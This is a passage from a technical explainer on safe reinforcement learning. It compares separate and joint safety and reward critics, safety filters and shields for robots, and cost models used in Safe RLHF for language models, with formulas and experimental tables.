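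Here μ is the critics' average, σ is their spread, β sets the amount of caution, and u_c and u_r are the weights on safety and reward, scaled so that their squares add to 1. Suppose both averages are 10, both spreads are 2, β is 1 and the weights are equal. The safety estimate is 8.6 whatever the correlation ρ. The reward estimate is also 8.6 when ρ is 0, but rises to 9.7 when ρ is −0.6. If ρ were below about −0.7, the correction would raise the reward estimate above the critics' average. The most negative average correlation in the experiments was −0.41.

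Li and colleagues tested four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling. The table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test runs.

| Critics | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, lower estimate of each score | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Joint networks, lower estimate of each score | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Joint networks, lower total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
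| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The one-legged hopper's average of 253 falls illustrates the risk of being cautious only about the total, although that average has a spread of 227. The humanoid result is the most striking, but the other three methods fell in over 90% of runs, so they had probably not learned to walk reliably in the training time they had. The comparison may therefore reflect how quickly the methods learn more than how safe the trained robots are.

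The "safety" signal in this test also included forward speed, so a high safety score could mean a stable robot or a fast one. The "reward" was only a deduction for effort. When Li and colleagues reduced the safety signal to staying upright, COP-Q was no safer than separate critics, and its training became unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. Falls were too rare for the critics to disagree much about safety, which made the correlation hard to estimate.

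In tasks with a cost budget, the weights come from the multiplier λ. According to the formula, COP-Q then raises the cost estimate by βσ_c·λ/√(1 + λ²). This increase is 0.71βσ_c when λ is 1 but only 0.10βσ_c when λ is 0.1, so the estimate becomes less cautious as λ falls. The estimate suits training, but a fixed threshold on it would classify the same action differently as λ changed. A classifier should use the average of the critics' cost estimates, with a margin that does not depend on λ.

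### When both critics share a network

The joint networks in the last table have a shared trunk and a separate output for each score. Sharing saves computation and lets each critic use features that the other has learned, but the same weights then have to predict both scores. Suppose that reducing the reward error calls for a change of +3 in a shared weight and reducing the cost error calls for −2. If both errors count equally, the weight changes by +1 and the cost prediction gets worse, while counting the cost error double changes the weight by −1 and makes the reward prediction worse. Such gradient conflicts also arise in the policy network, even when the critics are separate. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* describes them as a frequent cause of unstable training.

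The first two rows of the table give a rough idea of how much harm sharing does, since both methods take the lower estimate of each score. The two-legged Walker2d fell 88 times with joint networks and 19 times with separate ones. For the other three robots, the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, use a shared encoder for an agent that switches connections in a power grid. The encoder turns the grid's state into a list of features, and the two critics train together on

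reward error + λ × cost error

In this design, a higher λ makes the shared features more useful for predicting cost, while a separate fixed weight controls how strongly predicted cost affects the policy.

In the method as printed, the safety critic never affects the policy, because its output always lies between 0 and 1, while the penalty and the increase in λ apply only when the predicted cost exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues still report fewer overloads and voltage violations than with other methods. The improvement could come from a threshold below 1 in the actual code, or from the language model their system uses to suggest better actions for poor decisions in its stored experience.

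### One score learned from safe demonstrations

Sometimes nobody has recorded any costs, and the agent has only examples of safe behaviour. SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, then uses familiarity as a substitute for safety. A classifier estimates the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and a single critic learns from

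φ·r + (1 − φ)·log φ

With a task reward of 1, the combined reward is about 0.89 in a familiar state where φ is 0.9, and about −1.97 in an unfamiliar state where φ is 0.1. Training also discourages the critic from scoring actions in unfamiliar states above a comparable demonstrated action.

Papadopoulos and Vouros trained the agent on 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table compares this agent with one that ignored safety and with the human.

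| Task | SafeQIL: reward / cost | No safety method: reward / cost | Human: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 5.3 / 34 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 27.1 / 29 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | −3.8 / 70 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | −0.6 / 57 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL cut safety costs by 30% to 92%, but they were still far above the human's cost of zero, and in three tasks it earned less reward than the human. When used as a safety classifier, its score has the same weakness as a penalised critic's. A low value can also mean only that the human never visited that state.

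### Capping reward with a learned safety value

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, also trains the policy on one score but replaces the weighted sum with a minimum. A safety critic predicts the worst margin ahead under the current policy, using the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues. A joint critic learns

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ)·min{r, K·g(s)} + γ·min{r + E[V(s′)], K·Q_safe(s,a)}

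Here g is the safety margin, Q_safe is the safety critic's prediction, K is a scaling factor, and V(s′) is the highest joint score available in the next state. The full version also assumes an adversary disturbs the system as badly as it can within set limits.

When the safety terms are large, both minimums select the reward terms, and the equation reduces to the ordinary r + γE[V(s′)]. Suppose γ is 0.99, the reward is 1 and V(s′) is 60. If the scaled safety value is 80, the action scores 60.4. If it is −5, the action scores about −4.9, and it would score the same if V(s′) were 6,000. No amount of future reward can outweigh a negative safety value here, whereas enough future reward can outweigh the penalty in a penalised score.

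The joint critic and the safety critic depend on each other. The joint score determines the policy, the safety critic evaluates that policy, and its prediction caps the joint score. A tiny change in the joint score can change which action is best, which makes the safety values jump. The safety critic therefore has to learn faster than the joint critic, so that its predictions keep up with the slowly changing policy. In the theory, the ratio of the joint critic's step size to the safety critic's shrinks to zero.

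The paper proves that the joint score converges to the highest return that any policy can earn without leaving the viable states. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and makes several demanding assumptions:

- K is large enough that the cap never reduces the score of a safe action.
- Policies that stay in the viable states keep their worst safety value above some fixed positive amount.
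- The safety critic gives a clearly negative value to every action that could leave the viable states.
- Learning ends up close to a set of scores that makes the policy safe.

Discounting can break the third assumption, because it can give a certain but distant failure a positive score. Because of the fourth, the theorem does not show that an agent starting from random scores will become safe. The paper also states that it does not guarantee safety during training.

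JointSAC, the version with neural networks, departs further from the theory because its safety critic learns only twice as fast as its joint critic. It still did well on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary pushed the robot. The paper compared it with a safety filter that used a separately trained critic, and with standard multiplier methods with a budget of zero. The table gives the average reward and cost over 1,500 test runs for four of the tasks.

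| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | Multiplier method (PPO-Lagrangian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 2,238 / 0.00 | 1,152 / 0.00 | 2,296 / 0.36 |
| Walker2d with a speed limit | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 1,583 / 1.56 |

JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 in all 11 tasks. The safety filter's average cost was also close to zero in most tasks, so JointSAC's main advantage was its reward, which was higher in 10 tasks. This is probably because JointSAC's policy learns to work within the safety limits, while the filter overrides a policy trained without them.

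### Matching the scales of reward and safety

The minimum compares a total of future rewards with a safety margin, which may be a distance in metres. The comparison only makes sense if K puts them on a common scale. If the scaled safety value in the earlier example were 20 instead of 80, the action would score about 20 instead of 60.4, although it is perfectly safe. The paper gives a value of K that always prevents this:

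K* = (2 − γ)·R_max / ((1 − γ)·δ)

R_max is the largest reward per step, and δ is the lowest safety value of any policy that stays in the viable states. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, K* is 101/δ. If a safe policy may come within 0.01 of the limit, K has to be about 10,100, and if it may reach the limit, no finite K is enough. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies K* by 10, so the designer has to choose K based on the task reward, much like a failure penalty. But a K somewhat below K* mainly reduces reward, whereas a failure penalty that is too small can make the agent unsafe.

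In the neural network tests, K ranged from 200 to 1,200. For each task, the researchers chose the largest K that caused neither safety violations nor unstable training, so the low costs partly reflect this choice. Raising K generally increased the reward, but very high values made training unstable for Walker2d.

The paper also includes a test with 60,379 states and 9 actions, small enough for the researchers to calculate every value exactly without a neural network. An object moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest at 1.2 units. The table shows how much return each method lost compared with the best safe policy. None of the methods broke the limit.

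| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critics, best reward among safe actions | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Separate critics, safety filter | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Joint critic, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint critic, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint critic, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |

The paper calls the separate critics near-optimal. The joint critic recovered the remaining 0.30 when K was 20,000, but at 10,000 it did worse than either method with separate critics. The neural network tests all used far lower values of K, although the two sets of tasks have different rewards and margins.

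The separate critics lost some return because the reward critic was trained without a safety limit, so it ranked the safe actions partly by rewards that the agent could collect only by exceeding the limit. The best safe policy in this test came from a reward critic whose estimates assumed only safe actions at every future step. That design also keeps the two scores separate, and with exact values it loses no return and needs no K. With learned critics, a false acceptance would let the reward estimates include a dangerous action, and a false rejection would exclude a useful one.

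## What happens when a safety critic can veto actions?

If a safety critic can veto actions, the policy that pursues the task can train on reward alone. In theory, this separation doesn't reduce reward as long as the veto blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. Learned critics sometimes allow unsafe actions and block safe ones, and in tests they prevent many failures but usually not all. A veto can also stall learning, because many proposed actions may lead to the same executed action.

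### From proposal to executed action

At each step, the task policy proposes an action and the safety critic scores it. If the score passes the threshold, the system executes the action. Otherwise, a safety filter must replace it with another action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides such a filter into a monitor that measures the danger, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how the fallback intervenes.

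Take the car that is 50 metres from a wall at 100 km/h and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. Its task policy proposes holding speed for another tenth of a second, which would doom it. The gentlest braking that keeps the car viable during this step is about 2.9. A filter with an exact critic can respond in four ways:

- Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the car can only hold its speed, brake at 4 or brake at 8, the mask leaves the last two.
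- Resampling draws more proposals from the policy and discards those that fail, as SQRL does. This doesn't help if the policy only proposes variations on holding speed.
- Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal, which is braking at 2.9.
- A backup policy ignores the proposal and does what it has learned is safest, which is braking at 8.

Masking suits short lists of actions, and projection suits continuous actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that masking also needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, whereas a filter that replaces actions after the agent chooses them works with any algorithm.

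The four responses leave different amounts of room for error. If the car brakes fully from the next step on, the backup policy's choice leaves 1.8 metres to spare, braking at 4 leaves 0.4 metres, and projection leaves none. Projection interferes least with the task, but it puts the car exactly on the boundary of the doomed region, where a small error in the critic's estimate can cause a crash. Ju and colleagues add a conservative margin to the critic's condition for this reason, since their shield also changes the proposal as little as possible.

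When the critic is a neural network, even finding the closest action it accepts is difficult. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to play against opponents, searches for that action with a fixed number of gradient steps. If the search finds no accepted action, a learned fallback policy takes over.

### When no action passes

At 47 metres and 100 km/h, the car can no longer avoid failure, so an exact critic rejects every action. Projection is then undefined because there is no safe action. Pranger and Könighofer's mask falls back on the actions with the lowest risk. But an undiscounted failure critic gives every action a risk of 1, so, like the binary critic, it can't rank them.

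A filter can also fail to find a safe action when one exists. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs besides a correct optimisation method: up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the system can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### Why a correct veto costs no reward

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, studied problems in which damage must have a probability of exactly zero. Let D be 1 when a step causes damage and 0 otherwise. They add log(1 − D) to the reward, which is 0 for a harmless step and minus infinity for a damaging one. Their separation theorem states that the value of any policy then splits into two parts:

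V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + E[log(1 − D₀) + log(1 − D₁) + …]

The first part is the ordinary return. The second, called the barrier, is 0 if the policy never causes damage. If there is any chance of damage, the barrier is minus infinity, and so is the total, because no finite return can offset it. The theorem requires bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1.

An agent can therefore learn the barrier without knowing the reward. The best barrier value for an action, B(s,a), satisfies

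B(s,a) = E[log(1 − D) + max B(s′,a′)]

An action's value is 0 if some policy can avoid damage forever afterward, and minus infinity if none can. The binary critic that Castellano and others published in 2024 labels the same two cases 0 and 1.

These verdicts are easier to learn than returns, because a single failure is enough to prove an action unsafe. For a table of states and actions, Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of trials needed to find every unsafe action is at most

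(L + 1) · (number of state-action pairs) / ρ · log(number of pairs + 1)

Here L is the longest delay before damage can appear, and ρ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. With 100 states, 4 actions, a delay of 10 steps and a ρ of 0.1, the bound is about 264,000 trials. The proof assumes that the algorithm can try any action in any state. The algorithm starts by treating every action as safe and marks one as unsafe only after finding evidence that it is. Until it finishes, all its errors are therefore false acceptances, and some damage during training is unavoidable.

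Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, show that the task policy doesn't need to know about safety at all. They treat the filter as part of the environment and call it perfect if it meets two conditions in every viable state. It must always output an action that is certain to lead to another viable state, and it must leave every such action unchanged when the policy proposes it. Their theorem makes three claims:

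- The agent stays in viable states throughout training, whatever its policy proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place.
- A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment earns as much as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter runs after training.

The third claim holds because the filter doesn't change a safe policy's actions, so the best return in the filtered environment is at least as high as the best safe return. It can't be higher, because the filtered environment executes only safe actions. The theorem also requires that every run start in a viable state and that the rewards, the system's dynamics and the filter stay the same over time.

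### What a learned critic changes

Both theorems assume that every action is classified correctly, but the error rates measured in 2026 show that learned critics make mistakes. A false rejection can permanently reduce reward, and training can steer the policy towards dangerous actions that the critic wrongly accepts if those actions yield high reward. A critic that keeps learning also changes the filter, which violates the last condition.

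Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in a circle without hitting walls or pillars. Both used a learned critic and a learned fallback policy. The first filter accepted or rejected each action based on the critic's score. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop within a fixed time.

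Over five training runs per task, the filter that simulated the outcome had no violations. The one that trusted the critic had some, though fewer than an agent without a filter or one trained with constrained policy optimisation. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the other two. Imperfect networks can give reliable vetoes with the simulation check, but it needs an accurate simulator at run time and a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

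### Recovery RL

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) is an early system that separates task performance from safety using only learned networks. A task policy maximises reward, a recovery policy minimises predicted risk, and a single risk critic determines which of them acts at each step. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded examples of violations. A person can supervise the collection of these examples, which don't have to show the task being done well.

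The researchers compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. In one task, a robot had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling them, and learned to nudge the block away before grasping it. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL was 3 times more efficient. These ratios are relative to other methods and do not measure how often the robot still broke a constraint.

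Designers must also decide which action to record after an override. Suppose a car's task policy proposes holding speed and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the training data contains only the braking, the task policy learns nothing about its proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the task policy's data with the proposed action, so the policy learns what happens when it proposes holding speed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action. This is essential for a safety critic, because relabelled data would teach it that holding speed towards a wall is harmless.

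### How a veto can stall learning

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. A car might accelerate until the backup policy brakes, then accelerate again as soon as the critic allows it. Oh and colleagues call this "chattering" and cite earlier studies that observed it. Training the policy with the same filter that will be used later discourages this behavior, because the policy experiences the consequences of each override. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses this approach to teach robots to avoid unnecessary overrides.

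Projection creates a different problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls action aliasing. For the car at 50 metres, the filter turns every proposal between 0 and 2.9 into braking at 2.9, so the car does the same thing and earns the same reward in each case. If braking at 5 would be best for the task, a policy that proposes 1 gets no signal to brake harder, because proposing 1.1 has the same result.

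The paper compares two ways of training with projection. In the first, the filter is part of the environment and the critic scores the proposed action. An accurate critic gives the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action, so it has no slope across them. An inaccurate critic may have a slope there, which can help by chance. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, so the critic scores the executed action and the gradient passes back through the projection. The projection always removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary, however accurate the critic is.

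In theory, the two designs have the same optimal values. For algorithms that use stochastic policies and learn only the value of states, the individual training updates are also provably identical. The designs differ for deterministic policies. With TD3, which uses a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better in three of four tasks: balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and navigating around obstacles. The other design did slightly better in the fourth task, balancing a pendulum. Its poor results in the other three tasks came from several training runs that never converged.

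The paper tested three remedies, all based on the distance between the proposed and the executed action:

- A reward penalty subtracts a weight times the squared distance. With a weight of 1, proposing 0 costs the car 8.4 and proposing 2 costs only 0.8, so the policy again has a reason to brake harder.
- An extra loss adds the squared distance directly to the policy's training objective. It pulls proposals to the edge of the safe actions but no further, and it ignores later interventions.
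- A penalty critic predicts the discounted total of future penalties, which can move the policy well inside the safe actions.

The first remedy applies when the filter is part of the environment, and the other two when it is part of the policy. With TD3, both of these policy remedies improved performance in all four tasks. The penalty critic did better in the two balancing tasks and in energy management, where safety and performance largely align. The extra loss did better in navigation, where the best safe actions lie at the edge of what is safe. In every task, at least one of the two matched or beat the reward penalty, but building the filter into the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The paper compares each remedy's best result across four weights, so a designer who cannot tune the weight may gain less.

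Action aliasing is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which describes the result of an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy but doesn't guarantee that a particular gradient method will reach one. The experiments also used safe sets derived from known models. With a learned critic, the boundary between accepted and rejected actions would also be partly wrong.

### FAITH: a filter that is itself a network

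Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replace the search for a nearby safe action with a network that corrects the proposal in one pass. Their safety critic predicts the worst harm ahead, where a positive number means a violation. The filter network learns by minimising

(executed action − proposed action)² + λ · max{0, predicted harm + δ}

Here δ is a safety margin and λ is the weight on safety. The task policy trains on reward alone, on runs with the filter active. If no action is acceptable, the same formula pushes the filter towards the least harmful one, so the system needs no separate recovery mode. With ideal training, the predicted harm exceeds its minimum by at most the squared width of the action range divided by λ.

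The main test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of areas representing people. It walked in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. The comparison method filters only the robot's commanded walking speed, using a simple barrier with an adjustable setting. The table shows the share of 4,096 runs without a violation and the average return.

| Controller | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
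|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simple barrier, setting 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simple barrier, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the return earned without a filter. It had about 2 unsafe runs, compared with 12 for the simple barrier at almost the same return. In the second task, its safety lead was small enough to be due to chance, and its return was 31% below that of the next safest controller. The robot had learned to let itself fall away from the protected area, and falling did not count as unsafe.

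The researchers also removed parts of the system in a simulated driving task.

| Version | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| FAITH | 19.2 | 100% |
| Task policy trained without the filter | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| No data from the backup policy | 18.2 | 97.7% |
| Search over 1,025 sampled actions instead of the filter network | 18.8 | 96.9% |
| A quarter of the maximum λ | 19.0 | 95.3% |

Training without the filter halved the return, which supports the advice to train and deploy with the same filter. The search was 18 times slower than the network and less safe, possibly because it picks the accepted action closest to the proposed action, where a small error in the critic's score is enough to let an unsafe action through.

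FAITH removes the competition between safety and reward in the task policy, but its filter still has to balance safety against staying close to the proposed action. The weight λ sets that balance. In a simpler task, where a moving point had to stay within limits, setting λ to half its maximum kept 99.99% of runs safe, while setting it to a quarter of its maximum kept only 0.01% safe. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee, and their demonstrations on a real robot include no safety statistics.

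### RECREG: judging actions by the backup policy

Recovery RL's critic predicts the risk for the whole agent, including whatever the task policy does next. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *RECREG* that this makes the filter too cautious. Suppose an action leads to a state where the backup policy is always safe, but the whole agent still fails 5% of the time because the task policy sometimes makes a mistake that the filter misses. With a tolerance of 1%, Recovery RL rejects the action. RECREG trains its backup policy separately to minimise the probability of failure. It would accept the action, because it estimates the risk assuming that policy takes over immediately afterwards.

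Small accepted risks can add up, so RECREG sets a risk limit for each step, and these limits may not sum to more than the total tolerance ε. By Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, this keeps the total risk within ε for any task policy, provided that the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. Splitting a 5% tolerance equally over 500 steps allows 0.01% per step, which they consider typically too conservative.

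These conditions appear slightly too weak. Suppose the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 4%, and the limits are 0.5% for the first step and 4.5% for the second. The filter rejects the first proposal, but the backup policy faces the same 4% risk. At the second step, the filter may accept an action with another 4% risk, which brings the total to about 7.8%. Subtracting the initial risk from the budget would fix this.

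RECREG can use known dynamics, estimate them from experience or learn the risk directly. With estimated dynamics, the guarantee requires the agent to try each action in each state a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states. H is the number of steps within which danger must show up, and ε′ is smaller than the limit for one step. If H is 10 and ε′ is close to 0.01%, (H/ε′)² alone is about 10 billion.

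RECREG discourages rejected proposals by giving them a value of 0 when it trains the task policy. This works if rewards are never negative, as the convergence theorem assumes. If rewards can be negative, 0 could be the highest value available, and the policy would then keep making proposals that the filter rejects.

With known dynamics, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method with formal guarantees, in all four tasks where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. Its measured safety met the requirement in three tasks. In the fourth it was 95.1%, below the required 96% but within the measurement error. Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with a learned world model for the Atari game Seaquest, where one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. It earned more reward than the other methods with a low violation rate, but the theorems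 don't cover errors in the world model.

### Vetoing whole manoeuvres

A filter can also judge a longer behaviour, called an option, before the agent commits to it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), an agent crosses a simulated city, and each option takes it to the next intersection in one direction. The safety critic predicts the probability that the agent completes the whole option safely:

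P(s,o) = E[p · (β + (1 − β)·P(s′,o))]

Here p is the probability that the current step is safe, and β is the probability that the option ends in the next state. Options have limited length, so the critic needs no discount factor, and a late failure counts as much as an early one. The critic's prediction doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options, so the critic can learn before the task policy does.

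The method makes unsafe options less likely, and vetoes an option completely only if its predicted safety is 0. It multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's predicted safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the policy is equally likely to choose an option that is 99% safe and one that is 10% safe, the risky one's probability falls from 50% to 9%. If the policy instead gives the risky option a 90% probability, that probability falls only to 48%.

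In the larger of two cities, pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours and a military zone was always off limits. The agent whose critic learned during training had 87% fewer cumulative violations than an agent that used the same options without safety measures, and 83% fewer than one trained with a multiplier. Those two were the only other agents that consistently reached the goal. With a critic trained in advance, violations were close to zero.

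In the smaller city, the agent repeated its previous move 30% of the time instead of making the one it had chosen. The online critic reduced violations there by 75% compared with a shield that checks only the next step, and the critic trained in advance reduced them by 98%. Ascari and colleagues supplied the options and correct safety rules, and the agent's sensors had no noise. The critic also evaluates safety only up to the end of the option, so it could approve a safe drive to an intersection where every route onward is dangerous.

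### Shields computed from a known model

If a designer can write down how the environment works, software can calculate the risks instead of learning them. Pranger and Könighofer present TempestPy, a tool that computes, for every state and action, the lowest probability of failure that any later policy can achieve. A filter called a shield then blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold whenever a safer one is available. The shield works from the first step of training, so the agent doesn't have to learn what is dangerous by failing.

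The designer must supply a formal model of everything relevant to safety, a precise safety rule, a threshold, and a function that maps the agent's observations to model states. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that building the model can take considerable effort and expertise. The designer can model unknown behaviour as an opponent that always does its worst, which gives a worst-case guarantee. The guarantee applies only to the model, so a mistake in the model can make the shield accept unsafe actions.

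Small risks can still add up under an exact shield. In one of the paper's examples, the shield allows an action if the risk of failure within 15 steps is at most 5%. An agent could therefore take a 4% risk of immediate failure at every step and have an 87% chance of failing within 50 steps. RECREG addresses this accumulation with limits for each step.

Predictive filters need a model of the dynamics but not a table of all states. *Physical AI* describes them as accepting a proposed action only if they can find a backup trajectory that satisfies every constraint and ends in a known safe region. Otherwise, they choose the closest action that has such a trajectory. According to the survey, filters that rely on learned scores also need evidence that the scores are calibrated, that the tests cover the situations the system will encounter, and that the checks finish in time.

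## Do separate safety scores work for language models and the robots they steer?

Training a language model on separate scores for help and harm made its replies less harmful than training it on one mixed judgement. It is less clear how well such scores classify individual replies. The best-known harm score was about 86% accurate in its developers' tests, but it rejected at least 87% of the safe replies in another group's test. Filters have worked best where failure is a definite event, such as an unauthorised deletion.

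### How the terms carry over

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the user's request. The action can be the next token, a whole reply or, if the model operates software, a tool call such as deleting a file. The failure signal usually comes from people who judge the replies or from another model that imitates their judgements.

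A reward model scores the quality of a finished reply, and a cost model scores its harm. A value function predicts such a score from a partial reply. If a user asks how to launder money and the reply begins "Here is how", a cost model would give those three words a low harm score, but a value function can estimate how harmful the finished reply will be. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that many run-time checks on language models judge each step separately, so they may detect a bad outcome only after the model is committed to it.

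Doomed states, from which harm is unavoidable, are rare in plain text because a model can almost always stop before writing the harmful words. A high risk score for a partial reply therefore means the model will probably produce harmful text, though it could still avoid doing so. Tool calls are closer to robotics because some can't be undone, such as making a payment or deleting a database that has no backup.

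Language models also have far more actions to choose from. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁵ ten-token sequences. A filter cannot score them all, so it has to work with single tokens, a few sampled replies or a short list of action types.

### Separate labels for help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences between replies, and each preference is usually a single overall judgement. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead had workers rank each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Before ranking, the workers marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A detailed answer to someone who wants to become a serial killer could rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

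The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, by minimising

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − Σ log σ(s·C(reply))

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The label s is 1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one, and the sum covers both replies in the pair. The first term puts the two replies in the right order by cost. The second pushes the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it, so the sign of the cost shows whether a reply is classified as harmful.

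On test data, the sign matched the workers' labels for 95.6% of replies in the first round of training, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The drop coincided with the addition of prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. The paper doesn't report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. This was hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead, which lets harmless replies offset harmful ones. They enforced the limit by adjusting a multiplier during training. After three rounds, people judged 2.5% of replies to test prompts harmful, down from 53%, and the replies were also more helpful.

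The cost model would be less useful for screening the finished model's replies, because so few of them are harmful. If it misclassified 14% of harmful replies and 14% of safe ones, only about 13% of the replies it rejected would be harmful.

To test whether separate labels help, the researchers also collected single overall preferences for the first round's replies and trained a model on them. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Workers agreed with each other on 61.7% of the single judgements, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. Some of the benefit of separate labels therefore probably comes from asking people clearer questions, although they still often disagreed about safety.

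A second comparison kept both models but subtracted cost from reward at a fixed weight. None of the seven weights tested, between 0.01 and 100, balanced helpfulness and harm as well as the adjustable multiplier. In a third comparison, training on the output of a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than training on the full cost model. This suggests that a policy benefits from learning how harmful its replies are, even though classifying a reply as safe or unsafe requires only the sign of its cost.

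### A cost model that rejects safe replies

Later methods have mostly kept the two scores and changed the constraint. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also found that training on separate preferences improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a constraint that must hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward and cost as the model generates text. None of these constraints can be more reliable than the cost model.

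Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a user asks for information from government databases and is refused because social engineering is "dangerous and unethical". The cost model classified this refusal as unsafe. Their alternative, CS-RLHF, uses a cost model trained on 2,500 examples labelled as safe or unsafe.

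They used each system to generate replies to 1,000 prompts, then classified the replies with both cost models. The table shows how people judged the replies that each cost model accepted.

| Replies written by | Cost model | Accepted | Judged safe | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
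| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 56 |

At least 714 of Safe RLHF's replies were safe, but its own cost model accepted only 86 of them, a false rejection rate of at least 87%. The new model made far fewer false rejections but accepted nine times as many unsafe replies. Since at most 286 of these replies were unsafe, its false acceptance rate was at least 25%. By the same reasoning, the rate for Safe RLHF's cost model was between 3% and 11%. The two models seem to trade off the two kinds of error differently, and the test doesn't compare them at the same false acceptance rate.

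These results are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 86% that Dai and colleagues measured. The two studies used different prompts and different definitions of harm. Pandit and colleagues count any content that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user intends. That stricter definition would reduce the number of safe replies, so it doesn't explain why the older model rejected so many safe replies, but it does mean the two groups were working with different failure sets. People agree less about whether a novelist should get a realistic description of lock-picking than engineers do about whether a car has hit a wall.

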